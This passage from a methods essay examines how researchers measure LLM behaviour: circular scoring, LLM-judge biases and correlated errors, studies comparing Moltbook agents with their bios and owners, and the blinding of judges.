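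The same study shows how a program can mismeasure a trait. The program measured guardedness by counting phrases of refusal and deflection in the replies. These counts correlated with human ratings of guardedness at −.42, so people tended to rate models that used more of the phrases as less guarded. The prompts invited degrees of caution but seldom called for an outright refusal, and Contreras thinks the program mostly counted polite deflections. He decided not to interpret the result.

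Self-reported guardedness correlated with the same counts at .39. Without the human ratings, a researcher could easily have taken this as objective confirmation that models accurately report how cautious they are. Although the word list and the questionnaire had different scorers, the word list did not measure guardedness.

### Counted prompt features under two kinds of rater

Feature scores can also come from counting. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a program to measure 55 linguistic features in 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The features include the rates of different parts of speech and grammatical relations, and basic statistics such as word count. Four LLMs had answered each prompt, and GPT-4 had rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers correlated each feature with the prompt's average rating. After a correction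 for multiple testing, 49 of the 55 correlations were statistically significant.

Although a program scored the prompts, GPT-4 could still have created a correlation by underrating the kind of reply that certain prompts tend to produce, such as replies full of code. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 2,000 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had rated the replies for helpfulness. They also recalculated the correlations with prompt length held constant, by removing whatever word count could predict from the ranks of both the feature and the rating. For six of the features, the rank correlations were:

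| Feature of the prompt | GPT-4 | Humans | GPT-4, length held constant | Humans, length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | .257 | .150 | .024 | −.017 |
| Unresolved grammatical links | −.320 | −.128 | −.212 | −.015 |
| Whitespace | −.308 | −.127 | −.197 | −.010 |
| Unrecognised words | −.248 | −.077 | −.153 | .052 |
| Numerals | −.233 | −.172 | −.136 | −.116 |
| Word count | −.270 | −.166 | – | – |

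Prompt length accounts for most of the apparent replication in the first two columns of figures, where every correlation has the same sign under both raters. Longer prompts received lower-rated replies in both datasets, and the other features partly vary with length. For instance, lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as a text grows because words such as "the" recur. With length held constant, its correlation with the ratings nearly vanishes under both raters.

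Of the other four features, only the rate of numerals correlates negatively with both GPT-4 and human ratings. The correlations for whitespace and unresolved grammatical links disappear under human ratings, and the one for unrecognised words changes sign.

Chance does not explain why the correlations disappeared, because with 2,000 prompts a correlation near zero has a margin of error of only about .04. Noisier human ratings do not fully explain it either. The correlation for word count weakened from −.270 to −.166, or to about 60% of its original size. If noise had caused that drop and weakened every correlation by the same proportion, the length-adjusted correlation for grammatical links would have been about −.13, but it was −.015.

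The two datasets differ in both prompts and raters, so the results don't establish that GPT-4 is biased against replies to oddly formatted prompts. The oddly formatted prompts in UltraFeedback may be harder than those in HelpSteer2, in which case GPT-4 was right to rate the replies lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the results as associations that depend on the dataset and the judge. To separate the judge's effect from that of the prompts, they would need GPT-4 and people to rate the same replies. The correlation for numerals held even though both the raters and the prompts changed, which is a demanding test. The cause may be that prompts with many numbers tend to involve difficult tasks.

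The study also includes a case in which related models produced both sets of numbers, but the two sets did not correlate. GPT-4o mini predicted the GPT-4 ratings for 500 of the UltraFeedback prompts. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at −.001, and at −.024 when it first saw ten examples. OpenAI made both models, so if a shared developer were enough to create a correlation, one should have appeared here. This is only one task, though, and predicting a rating is different from scoring a property such as warmth.

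### When a model rates its own answers

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, used synthetic survey answers to test the common worry that a model will rate its own work too generously. Researchers who use LLMs to simulate respondents often have a model write an answer in words and then have the same model convert it to a number, which he compares to letting students grade their own exams.

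In one study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 answers to survey questions in five personal styles. Each answer was meant to express a particular point on a scale from 1 to 5, such as "very dissatisfied". Haiku then rated all the answers without seeing the intended points. GPT-4o also rated them, as did a method based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This method compares an answer's embedding with those of five sample statements, one for each point on the scale, and gives the most weight to the closest.

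On average, Haiku rated its own answers 0.23 points too low. GPT-4o rated them 0.15 points too low, and the embedding method rated them 0.08 points too high. Circular scoring therefore does not always inflate scores. The small gap between Haiku and GPT-4o also suggests that most of Haiku's error did not come from rating its own text. In a separate test on 69 answers written by a person, Haiku missed the expected rating nine times, and eight of those ratings were too low.

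Vera Pichardo also reports that Haiku's errors were "compressed", with a variance of 0.21 compared with 0.87 for the embedding method. The smaller variance mostly means that Haiku came closer to the intended points, which it hit exactly for 73% of the answers, against 50% for the embedding method. It doesn't show that Haiku squeezed its ratings into the middle of the scale, because the figures describe the errors, not the ratings. GPT-4o's errors had almost the same variance as Haiku's (0.23), so the small variance, too, has little to do with self-rating.

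The target rating is itself an imperfect standard. If Haiku wrote an angry answer when the target was 2 ("somewhat dissatisfied"), a rating of 1 would be correct. The results fit this explanation, since Haiku's ratings fell furthest below the target, by 0.66 points, when the target was 2. Only human ratings of the 345 answers could show whether the error was in the writing or the rating.

The experiment measured how high the scores were, and adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation. It therefore cannot show whether circular scoring inflates correlations. A test of that would also have needed the model to rate some property of the instructions it wrote from.

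Choosing a replacement scorer is difficult. GPT-4o gave the same rating as Haiku to 86% of the answers, so using it instead would have changed little and kept any errors the two models share. The embedding method works quite differently, but its larger errors would probably make a real correlation look weaker.

### One judge and 21 properties

In *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, Do, Dinh and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to score both sides of every correlation. They collected 969 prompts, mostly from research papers and public collections, and had GPT-4o rate each one on 21 properties, including politeness, clear objectives and safety. Of the 210 pairs of properties, 17 correlated at .7 or more. For example, prompts that scored high on stating their objectives also scored high on breaking a task into steps. The researchers therefore suggest that prompt writers improve some of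 the properties together.

These correlations are between features rather than between features and behaviour, but GPT-4o scored all of the features, so a halo effect in its ratings could account for some of the correlations.

The researchers checked GPT-4o against labels that three of them had agreed on for 50 random prompts, covering every property. With ordinary judging instructions, GPT-4o's agreement with these labels was close to chance for most properties. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was below .15 for 15 of the 21 properties. The researchers then added a step-by-step grading scheme and told GPT-4o to give credit only for what was explicit in a prompt. Agreement improved considerably, and they used the revised instructions for all the prompts.

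This check makes it less likely that GPT-4o misunderstood a property altogether. Good agreement on two properties also limits how much of their correlation the judge could have created. Suppose two properties are unrelated and their ratings correlate at .70 only because of the judge's habit. If the habit makes up the same share of the variance in each rating, that share must be 70%, which leaves at most 30% for the property itself. Such ratings would correlate with perfectly accurate labels at no more than √.30, or about .55. If the actual agreement were clearly higher than that for both properties, the judge could not have produced the whole correlation.

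A scoring habit shared across properties could still have produced much of the observed correlation. If the property being rated accounts for 60% of each rating's variance and the shared habit accounts for the other 40%, each rating correlates with accurate labels at √.60, or .77, which most researchers would consider good. The observed correlation between two properties would be 0.6ρ + 0.4, where ρ is their true correlation, so a true correlation of .50 would appear as .70. Checking the properties one at a time cannot reveal this inflation, because the shared error can be detected only by comparing the errors in one property's ratings with the errors in another's.

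The human labels may also have a halo effect, because the same three people labelled all 21 properties, and GPT-4o could have matched it. The researchers revised the judging instructions to fit these 50 prompts, so agreement is probably lower on other prompts.

The 50 prompts would allow a more direct test of shared error. For each strongly correlated pair of properties, one could correlate the human labels for the first with GPT-4o's ratings of the second, much as Campbell and Fiske's example paired an interview with a checklist. Suppose GPT-4o's own ratings of the two properties correlated at .70. If the human–GPT-4o correlation was also near .70, biases specific to GPT-4o could not be the main cause. If it was only .20, those biases might be the main cause, provided that the human labels were reliable. Fifty prompts are enough to distinguish these results, since the 95% interval for a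 correlation of .70 would be about .52 to .82. Do and colleagues also computed the correlations with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, which can reveal biases specific to GPT-4o.

In a separate experiment, they changed the prompts and marked the models' answers right or wrong, without using judges. Adding "Please" to a reasoning prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 76% to 83.5%. The same word lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen 2.5 model from 55% to 45.5%. A judge's preference for polite text could not have produced either result. But every accuracy they report for these prompt changes is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 questions per test. If so, the drop from 88.5% to 87% for OpenAI's o3-mini amounts to three questions.

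## When the feature and the outcome share wording or definition

A second scorer can reveal the first scorer's habits, but it cannot remove the overlap when the feature and the outcome measure partly the same thing. Suppose that 20 of 40 system prompts contain the sentence "answer in under 50 words", and a researcher uses a program to count the words in the replies. Replies average 45 words under those prompts and 150 under the others, and within each group the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 30. The correlation between containing the sentence and reply length is then −.87. Replacing the program with a person or an LLM would hardly change this figure, because their counts would be similar. The correlation shows only that the model followed the instruction.

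The overlap is harder to notice when it affects only part of a score. Suppose a warmth scale for prompts averages four items, one of which asks whether the prompt tells the model to validate the user. The items have equal variance and are uncorrelated with one another. The validation item correlates at .80 with how much the replies agree with the user, and the other three items have zero correlation with that agreement. The whole scale then correlates with agreement at .80/√4, or .40. If the researcher drops the validation item, the correlation falls to zero. Two perfectly accurate judges would both obtain .40 with the full scale, so getting the same result from both wouldn't rule out the overlap.

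### From restatement to discovery

To find such overlaps, the researcher can check whether someone could predict the scores from the prompts alone. She gives a colleague the prompts and the scoring rule, but not the replies, and asks him to predict each score assuming the model simply does what its prompt says. Without that assumption, he might also predict that warm prompts will produce agreement because of his beliefs about how companies train models. That would be a theory about behaviour, which the data could prove wrong.

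If a prompt says "answer in under 50 words" and the outcome is word count, a researcher can predict the correlation without running the evaluation. The result is almost as predictable if the prompt says "be concise" and an LLM judge rates how quickly each reply gets to the point. The instruction and the rubric share no words, but they define the same property, so the score still measures whether the model followed the instruction.

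A word limit might reduce hedging even if the prompt doesn't mention it, because phrases such as "it may be that" take up space. Part of the relation is also arithmetic. At a constant rate of two hedges per 100 words, a 150-word reply contains three hedges on average and a 45-word reply contains 0.9. The number of hedges per reply would therefore correlate with the word limit even if the rate of hedging didn't change. Counting hedges per 100 words removes this effect, and the colleague can then only guess whether the rate will rise or fall.

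Factual accuracy overlaps less with a prompt's request for short replies. A short reply might be more accurate because it makes fewer claims, or less accurate because the model leaves out reasoning it needed to reach the right answer. We can't predict from the prompt alone whether accuracy will rise or fall, so a correlation in either direction would be informative. But the scoring rule can still make the score depend on length. Long replies have more chances to fail if a judge counts errors per reply, as do short replies if the rubric requires a complete explanation. Measuring the share of questions with a correct final answer avoids both problems.

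Few real prompts fall neatly into one of these cases. In the warmth study from the first section, some of the 40 prompts may include "never contradict the customer" while others don't mention disagreement. The colleague could mark the prompts that specify how much the model should agree, and the researcher could recalculate the correlation without them. If warmth still predicted agreement among the remaining prompts, restatement could not be the whole explanation. The smaller sample would widen the confidence interval, though.

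### Measuring compliance

Obedience is still worth measuring in its own right, because models do not follow every instruction. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that agents on Moltbook carried out the steps of the site's checklist but mostly ignored its general advice. Anyone who deploys a model needs to know which instructions it follows, which is also why it is useful to have Wilson and colleagues' result for the agent they told to speak rarely.

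Correlation is a poor measure of compliance. Suppose three prompts set limits of 25, 50 and 100 words, and the replies run to 50, 100 and 200 words. The limits correlate perfectly with the lengths, although the model exceeded every limit. If all the prompts set the same limit and the model always respected it, there would be no correlation to calculate. A study of compliance should compare each reply with its instruction and report the share of replies that followed it.

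A high rate of compliance also provides little evidence about how a model responds to prompts that lack the instruction. To find out whether prompts written in short, clipped sentences predict short replies, the researcher has to test prompts that set no length limit.

### Two studies of Moltbook, two definitions of a match

Two studies examined how closely agents' posts on Moltbook match something one might expect to shape them. They reached almost opposite conclusions, largely because they defined a match differently.

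Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' public bios with what the agents then did, using 1.3 million posts made over 40 days. On average, a bio and its agent's posts shared 2.3% of their vocabulary, and 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their bio. The researchers conclude that bios rarely predict behaviour.

In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared agents on Moltbook with their owners. The site links each agent to its owner's Twitter account, which gave them 10,659 pairs from its first week. They applied the same 43 text measures to the owner's tweets and the agent's posts, covering topics, moral and political values, emotion and style. Nearly all of the measures count words or characters, for example crypto terms per 1,000 words. On 37 of the 43, higher-scoring owners tended to have higher-scoring agents. They conclude that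 agents systematically reflect their owners.

| | Bio study | Owner study |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the agent's posts | The agent's own bio | The owner's tweets |
| What counts as a match | Shared words, or a post in a community on the bio's topic | Similar rank among owners and among agents |
| Comparison with random pairs | None reported | 10,000 re-pairings |
| Result | 2.3% overlap; 97.9% never in a matching community | 37 of 43 correlations significant; median .067, largest .174 |

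The 2.3% is the number of distinct words that appear in both an agent's bio and its posts, divided by the number that appear in either. Because bios are short and posts are long, this fraction can hardly be large. If a bio has 10 distinct words and the agent's posts have 300, the overlap is only 3.3% even when every word of the bio appears in the posts. To interpret the 2.3%, we would need to compare it with the overlap between an agent's posts and another agent's bio. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that counting shared words misses similarity of meaning.

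The community measure is also strict in that it might miss an agent whose posts fit its bio. Most bios are taglines, and 62% of agents describe themselves as related to AI or technology. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists one prominent agent whose whole description is "The King of Moltbook", and it is hard to say which community would match that. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't explain how they matched bios to communities. They do show that 63.4% of posts went to one community, "general", which every posting example in the site's instructions used. An agent that described itself as an AI researcher and wrote about AI in "general" might therefore count as a mismatch, even though it had followed the instructions.

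Luo and colleagues' definition of a match is lenient because a correlation ignores differences in level. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, agents averaged .447 and owners .129, so the agents sounded much more positive than their owners. Sentiment still counts as one of the 37 matches, with a correlation of .067, because more positive owners tended to have slightly more positive agents.

With more than 10,000 pairs, even a correlation of about .02 is statistically significant, so the count of 37 shows that the links exist but not that they are strong. The largest correlation, .174, is for the share of capital letters. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, an owner in the top half for capital letters would have an agent in the top half about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the median correlation of .067, it would be 52%.

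The true links may be stronger than the correlations suggest, because Luo and colleagues had at most ten tweets per owner and half of the agents had written no more than two posts. Such small samples add random error, which weakens correlations. Luo and colleagues also compare their results with an estimate that one person's style correlates at only .10 to .15 across platforms. This may not be a suitable benchmark, since the work they cite for it is, judging by its title, about how speakers adapt to each other in dialogue.

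The 37 results also amount to fewer than 37 separate findings, because some of the measures overlap by definition. For example, the positive, negative and neutral shares of a text add up to one, so an increase in one means a decrease in at least one of the others.

The two studies overlap on one question, whether agents resemble their owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared owners' Twitter bios with agents' bios, found an overlap of 1.9%, and concluded that agents rarely inherit their creator's identity. But 71.1% of the owners had a default profile picture and no bio. If the average overlap includes those owners, it had to be low. An agent whose bio describes a helpful assistant, unlike its owner's, can still write about Bitcoin more than most agents because its owner does. Both sets of figures can therefore be correct, but each conclusion depends on how the study defined resemblance.

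### What bios reveal about configuration

Neither study observed the configuration. Owners set it in private files such as SOUL.md, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) suggests that some owners give their agents precise directions while others leave them much latitude. According to Luo and colleagues, the agent draws on those files to write its own bio when it registers. A bio is therefore closer to a model's self-description than to a configuration feature. A mismatch between bio and posts could mean that the agent ignored its configuration, that the bio summarised the configuration badly, or that the agent later changed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles.

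Luo and colleagues used bios to test whether explicit configuration explains the resemblance between owners and agents. They repeated the analysis on about 5,300 agents with no bio, and 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant, with a median of .074 across all 43 measures. This is good evidence that the bios do not produce the resemblance, but an agent without a bio may still have a long SOUL.md file. The researchers say they cannot rule out that owners specified topics, values and style together in one file.

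A match between owner and agent may only restate the configuration, depending on what the owner's SOUL.md contains. If the file includes "write about crypto, in my style", the agent is following an instruction. If it includes nothing like that and the agent picked up the owner's habits from working with them, the match is a more surprising finding. Luo and colleagues favour the second explanation, but say their evidence is consistent with it and does not prove it. To apply the test above, someone would have to read the files and try to predict the posts from them.

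### What random re-pairing rules out

Moltbook's users mostly discuss the same few subjects, so an agent might resemble its owner only because it resembles everyone there. To check, Luo and colleagues randomly reassigned the agents to owners 10,000 times and recalculated the correlations each time. The same 37 correlations exceeded what the random pairs produced.

Correlations across the random owner-agent pairs averaged zero to within rounding. This is expected, because a habit that all agents share doesn't affect a correlation, just as a judge's constant leniency doesn't. The re-pairings therefore mainly confirm that chance did not produce the 37 results. They are more informative for a second measure, the similarity between embeddings of an owner's tweets and an agent's posts, which averaged .287 for real pairs and .205 for random ones. Most of the raw similarity was therefore common to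 the whole platform, and the remaining .082 was specific to real pairs.

Re-pairing cannot show what causes the match, because it breaks every link between an owner and an agent at once. One possible link is topic. An owner who trades crypto may have an agent that posts about crypto, and crypto posts may have their own tone and vocabulary, so a single shared topic could produce a match on many measures. Luo and colleagues tested this by re-pairing agents only among pairs that mentioned the same combination of six topics. Of the 30 significant measures unrelated to topic, 28 still matched more closely in the real pairs than in the random ones.

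This weakens the topic explanation considerably but doesn't eliminate it. The groups record only whether a topic appears, so a pair that mentions Bitcoin once can share a group with a pair that discusses nothing else. The word lists are also crude. The crypto list includes "eth" and "sol", and the researchers say they counted any word beginning with a listed term, which would include "ethics" and "solution". Because the same program scored both sides, an owner and an agent who both write about ethics would both gain crypto points.

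Language is another possible link, and neither kind of re-pairing holds it constant. The word lists are English, and for most measures the program first deletes all characters outside the basic Latin set, which removes nearly all of a Japanese text. Suppose that in 3% of pairs both owner and agent write in Japanese, and that in the rest the owner's rate of English pronoun use is unrelated to the agent's. The Japanese pairs would be at the bottom of both rankings for pronoun use, which alone would produce a rank correlation of about .09. The real effect would be smaller, since many short English texts also contain no pronouns of a given kind, but .09 is larger than the study's median correlation. A shared language is a real link between owner and agent, but this single link could produce correlations on dozens of measures. Repeating the analysis on only the pairs who both write in English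 would show how much language matters.

### Posts that people wrote

Some owners may also have written their agents' posts, in which case the study would have compared those owners with themselves. Luo and colleagues say the site's design prevents this, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an API key (the password a program uses to reach the site) could post as any registered agent. *When Agents Talk* also describes people getting around the site's verification to run spam campaigns.

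Luo and colleagues used posting times to look for human posters. One filter removed 942 agents based on signs such as long silences and few posts at night, and 36 of the 37 correlations remained significant. A second filter removed 2,142 agents that posted at very irregular intervals, and 32 correlations remained significant. The correlations barely changed in size, which suggests that they were not produced by a few obvious human posters.

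However, both filters need at least three posts from an agent, and only 4,197 of the 10,659 agents had that many. The other 61% stayed in the sample unchecked. The second filter flagged about half of the agents it could assess, so either human posting was common or irregular timing is a poor sign of it. Irregular timing seems likely to be a poor sign, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined, some of which posted several times a second. The filters also cannot detect when an owner dictates a post and lets the agent publish it.

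### The timing of the tweets

Luo and colleagues collected each owner's ten most recent tweets on 7 February 2026 and did not restrict them to tweets from before the agent's creation. Moltbook had opened on 28 January, and the posts in the study end on 2 February. An owner who tweeted twice a day would therefore have contributed only tweets written after the agent's last post in the data. This collection method, described in the paper's data section, contradicts the introduction, which says that the owners' Twitter histories "strictly predate" the agents' arrival on Moltbook and that the agents therefore cannot have influenced the tweets.

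Such an owner might have quoted the agent or tweeted about whatever it was discussing. The researchers removed the standard tweets that owners post to claim their agents, but only if they contained all three of the words "claiming", "agent" and "moltbook". A tweet such as "look what my agent posted today" would remain, and "agent" is one of the words that count towards the AI topic.

This could also affect one of their checks. Among owners with a full ten usable tweets, the correlation rose from .166 to .219 for crypto and from .101 to .170 for AI. Luo and colleagues suggest that more text makes the scores less noisy, which is plausible. But people who tweet often are also more likely to have tweeted after their agent started posting. The researchers recorded when each tweet was posted and when each agent was created, so they could drop tweets posted after the agent's creation and recalculate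 all 43 correlations.

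## What makes a second judge independent

A second judge removes the first judge's biases from a correlation only if it does not share them. It is independent if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the judge that scored the other variable. Suppose one LLM rates the 40 prompts for warmth and another rates the replies for agreement. The second is independent if it is no more likely to overrate the replies when the first has overrated the prompt. Two models with different names or makers can still have correlated errors.

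Measuring φ, the correlation between two scorers' habits across prompts and replies, directly would require knowing the true warmth of every prompt and the true agreement of every reply. Researchers have instead measured how often different judges make mistakes on the same texts. Two models that misread the same texts probably have habits in common, but this evidence is indirect, and the figures below can't be used as values of φ.

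### The effective number of judges

Suppose k judges score the same item, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors correlates at r. The average of their k scores then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0, k judges count as k independent judges, and when r is 1 they count as one. For any r above 0, n approaches 1/r as k grows, so adding more judges eventually makes little difference.

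Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and their majority counted as the right answer. Across the 36 pairs of judges, errors correlated at .391 on average, so

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × .391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

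All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying that judge required the right answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten judges, which were really five small open-weight models with two prompts each. One prompt asked the model to choose between two replies, and the other asked it to rate them before choosing. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, a dataset that marks one reply in each pair as better, the errors correlated at .206:

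n = 10 / (1 + 9 × .206) = 10 / 2.854 = 3.50

The ten small judges' errors are less correlated, but the judges are also less accurate. They averaged 63% accuracy on a subset of 400 pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and errors that come from guessing do not correlate. On the same pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right on 93.3% of pairs, against 60.3% for the ten small judges with ties counted as wrong. The effective number of judges measures only how much precision a panel loses through shared errors, so a panel with a lower effective number can still be more accurate.

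### Whether a different maker helps

The largest study of shared errors found that models from the same company share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. It measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choices would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where they would give 33%. With accuracy held constant, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Having the same base architecture, which the researchers knew only for the first leaderboard, added 7.6.

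The two studies of judges found a smaller family effect. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between judges' errors was only .047 higher within model families than across them. The panel had only two same-family pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at .603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93.

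Hossain and colleagues predicted before their analysis that model family would affect how strongly judges' errors correlate, and the direction of the effect depended on the dataset. The correlation was .078 lower for same-family pairs than for different-family pairs on RewardBench, and .19 higher on UltraFeedback. But each family in that panel had only one model, so a same-family pair was the same model with two different prompts. Among frontier judges, the correlation was .40 for pairs of Gemini models and .42 for pairs from different providers.

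Kim and colleagues have the strongest evidence on this question, because they compared tens of thousands of pairs and adjusted for accuracy. However, their measure differs from what can be measured on a task with two options, where two wrong judges always give the same answer and only the overlap in which items they get wrong can vary. They found that more accurate models shared more errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Most likely, a shared developer adds a little to a much larger overlap among all capable models. Choosing a judge from another company is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it protects only weakly against shared errors.

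In Hossain and colleagues' study, errors were least correlated between frontier judges and small open-weight ones, at .07, probably partly because of guessing by the small models. Coin flips would be independent of every judge, but using them to score the replies would reduce any real correlation to zero.

### Asking the same judge again

Repeated ratings from one model are even less independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models ten times per item whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, with some randomness in the models' choice of words. On the version of the test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ratings of the same item correlated at .50 to .93, even among items with the same correct verdict. By the formula above, ten ratings were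 equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Averaging a judge's ratings reduces random error but not the judge's systematic bias. For the model whose ratings were least correlated with each other, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number of independent ratings from 1.81 to 1.89, and no number of ratings would raise it above 1.99.

### When the judge is related to the model it judges

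A judge may also favour replies written by certain models. A judge with self-preference tends to score its own replies higher than equally good replies by other models, and a judge with family preference does the same for replies by models in its family. High scores for its own or its family's replies are not enough to show either preference, because those replies may be better.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two explanations by using human scores as a measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators rated every answer, and the same nine models then acted as judges. In simplified form, the regression for one judge is

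J = a + βS + γ·own + λ·family

J is the judge's score and S is the average human score for the same reply. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the reply, and "family" is 1 if a different model from its family did. The terms a and β account for a judge being more lenient than people or using the scale differently, and γ is the remaining bonus for the judge's own work. In the researchers' example, β is .8, γ is .25 and a is zero, so when people give two replies .5 each, the judge gives .65 to its own and .40 to the other.

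GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both overrated their own replies. GPT and Claude judges also favoured replies from other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own replies. The resulting score increases were small, around .02 in some comparisons, but the difference in average score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also small.

The method depends on reliable human scores, but the annotators did not agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.28. If we treat that as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.54. If a judge scored quality perfectly and its own replies were 0.2 points better than the rest, the regression would attribute only 54% of that difference to quality, and the other 0.09 points would look like self-preference.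 The researchers acknowledge that noisy human ratings can inflate their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from a family of LLMs left out of the comparison, which counts somewhat against noise as the explanation.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared replies of equal quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. For a baseline, it also judged pairs written by other models, with one answer in each pair designated in its place, and it picked the designated answer both times in 43.4%. The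 difference of 30.7 percentage points was the largest of the 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9. Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others, so a judge's relation to the model it scores can lower scores as well as raise them.

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will pick its own, but when two other models wrote the pair, the designated answer is as likely to be the shorter one. The figure therefore mixes self-preference with a general preference for the style the judge writes in. The standard of equal quality is also uncertain, since scores from the two scoring models correlated at only .658.

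Preference leakage is a less visible form of relatedness, in which a model picks up the judge's preferences through its training data. For example, a developer might train a small model on text written by GPT-4o and then use GPT-4o to judge it. The two models have different names and perhaps different makers, but the small model's output may resemble the judge's own. Researchers often can't check for this because developers seldom publish their training data.

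In the warmth study, one model wrote all 2,000 replies, so the correlation would not change if the judge gave that model a constant bonus. The bonus matters if it varies with the prompt, for instance if the judge recognises a related model's usual style but not its style when prompted to play a pirate. It matters most when the configuration feature is the choice of model, because the bonus then goes to some configurations and not others. Kim and colleagues showed how such a bonus can arise without favouritism. They used one model's answers as the key for marking the rest, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

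### Blinding

Even two judges with no shared biases can produce a circular correlation if either sees the other's material. They are independent only if the one scoring behaviour doesn't see the configuration and the one scoring the configuration doesn't see the replies. Suppose a reply says only "I can see why you'd think that." A judge that has just read "you are a warm, supportive companion" may take this as agreement, while a judge that has read "you are a strict examiner" may take it as polite doubt. The same reply would then get a higher agreement score under the warm prompt.

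The researcher can prevent this by sending the judge each reply in a separate call, in random order, without the system prompt or any label that identifies the reply. The judge still needs the user's question and a note of the mistake in it.

Some scores require knowledge of the configuration. If a pharmacy's bot declines to give a dose because its operator forbids medical advice, a helpfulness judge who doesn't know the rule will mark the reply down as evasive. The researcher can tell the judge the rule in one neutral sentence, using the same wording for every prompt that contains the rule, and leave out the persona and tone. She can also split the score between two judges. One, without the prompt, records whether the reply gave a dose, and the other, with the prompt, records whether that was allowed. Only the first record goes into the correlation.

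If a researcher has already shown the judge the prompts, she can measure how much they skewed its scores. She takes 100 replies and has the judge score each one twice in separate calls, once beside a warm prompt and once beside a cold one. The replies are identical, so any consistent difference between the two sets of scores comes from reading the prompt.

A judge that cannot see the prompt may still infer it from the reply. A reply that begins "Sunny here, your cheerful study buddy!" reveals most of it. The researcher can test the blinding by asking the judge which of two prompts produced a reply. The blinding works if the judge is right about half the time and fails if it is right 90% of the time. Deleting names, greetings and emoji helps, but it can also remove the behaviour being measured. "Great question, you're so right to ask" is evidence of a warm prompt, but it is arguably also a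 small act of agreement. If the question is only whether the model accepted the mistake, a person or a program could extract the reply's answer to "do antibiotics cure colds?" and show the judge only that.

Withholding information from a judge through blinding does not change its scoring preferences. A judge that gives extra points to lively writing will do so whether or not it has seen the prompt that caused the liveliness.

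### A multitrait-multimethod matrix for the warmth study

Campbell and Fiske's matrix makes shared habits visible by having at least two methods each measure at least two traits. In the warmth study, two LLM judges would each rate all the prompts for warmth and all the replies for agreement, in separate calls. Suppose that true warmth and true agreement correlate at .30 and that the two judges' habits are unrelated. With the variance shares used earlier (60% construct, 20% habit and 20% random error), the matrix is:

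| | Warmth, judge 1 | Agreement, judge 1 | Warmth, judge 2 | Agreement, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, judge 1 | (.80) | | | |
| Agreement, judge 1 | .38 | (.80) | | |
| Warmth, judge 2 | .60 | .18 | (.80) | |
| Agreement, judge 2 | .18 | .60 | .38 | (.80) |

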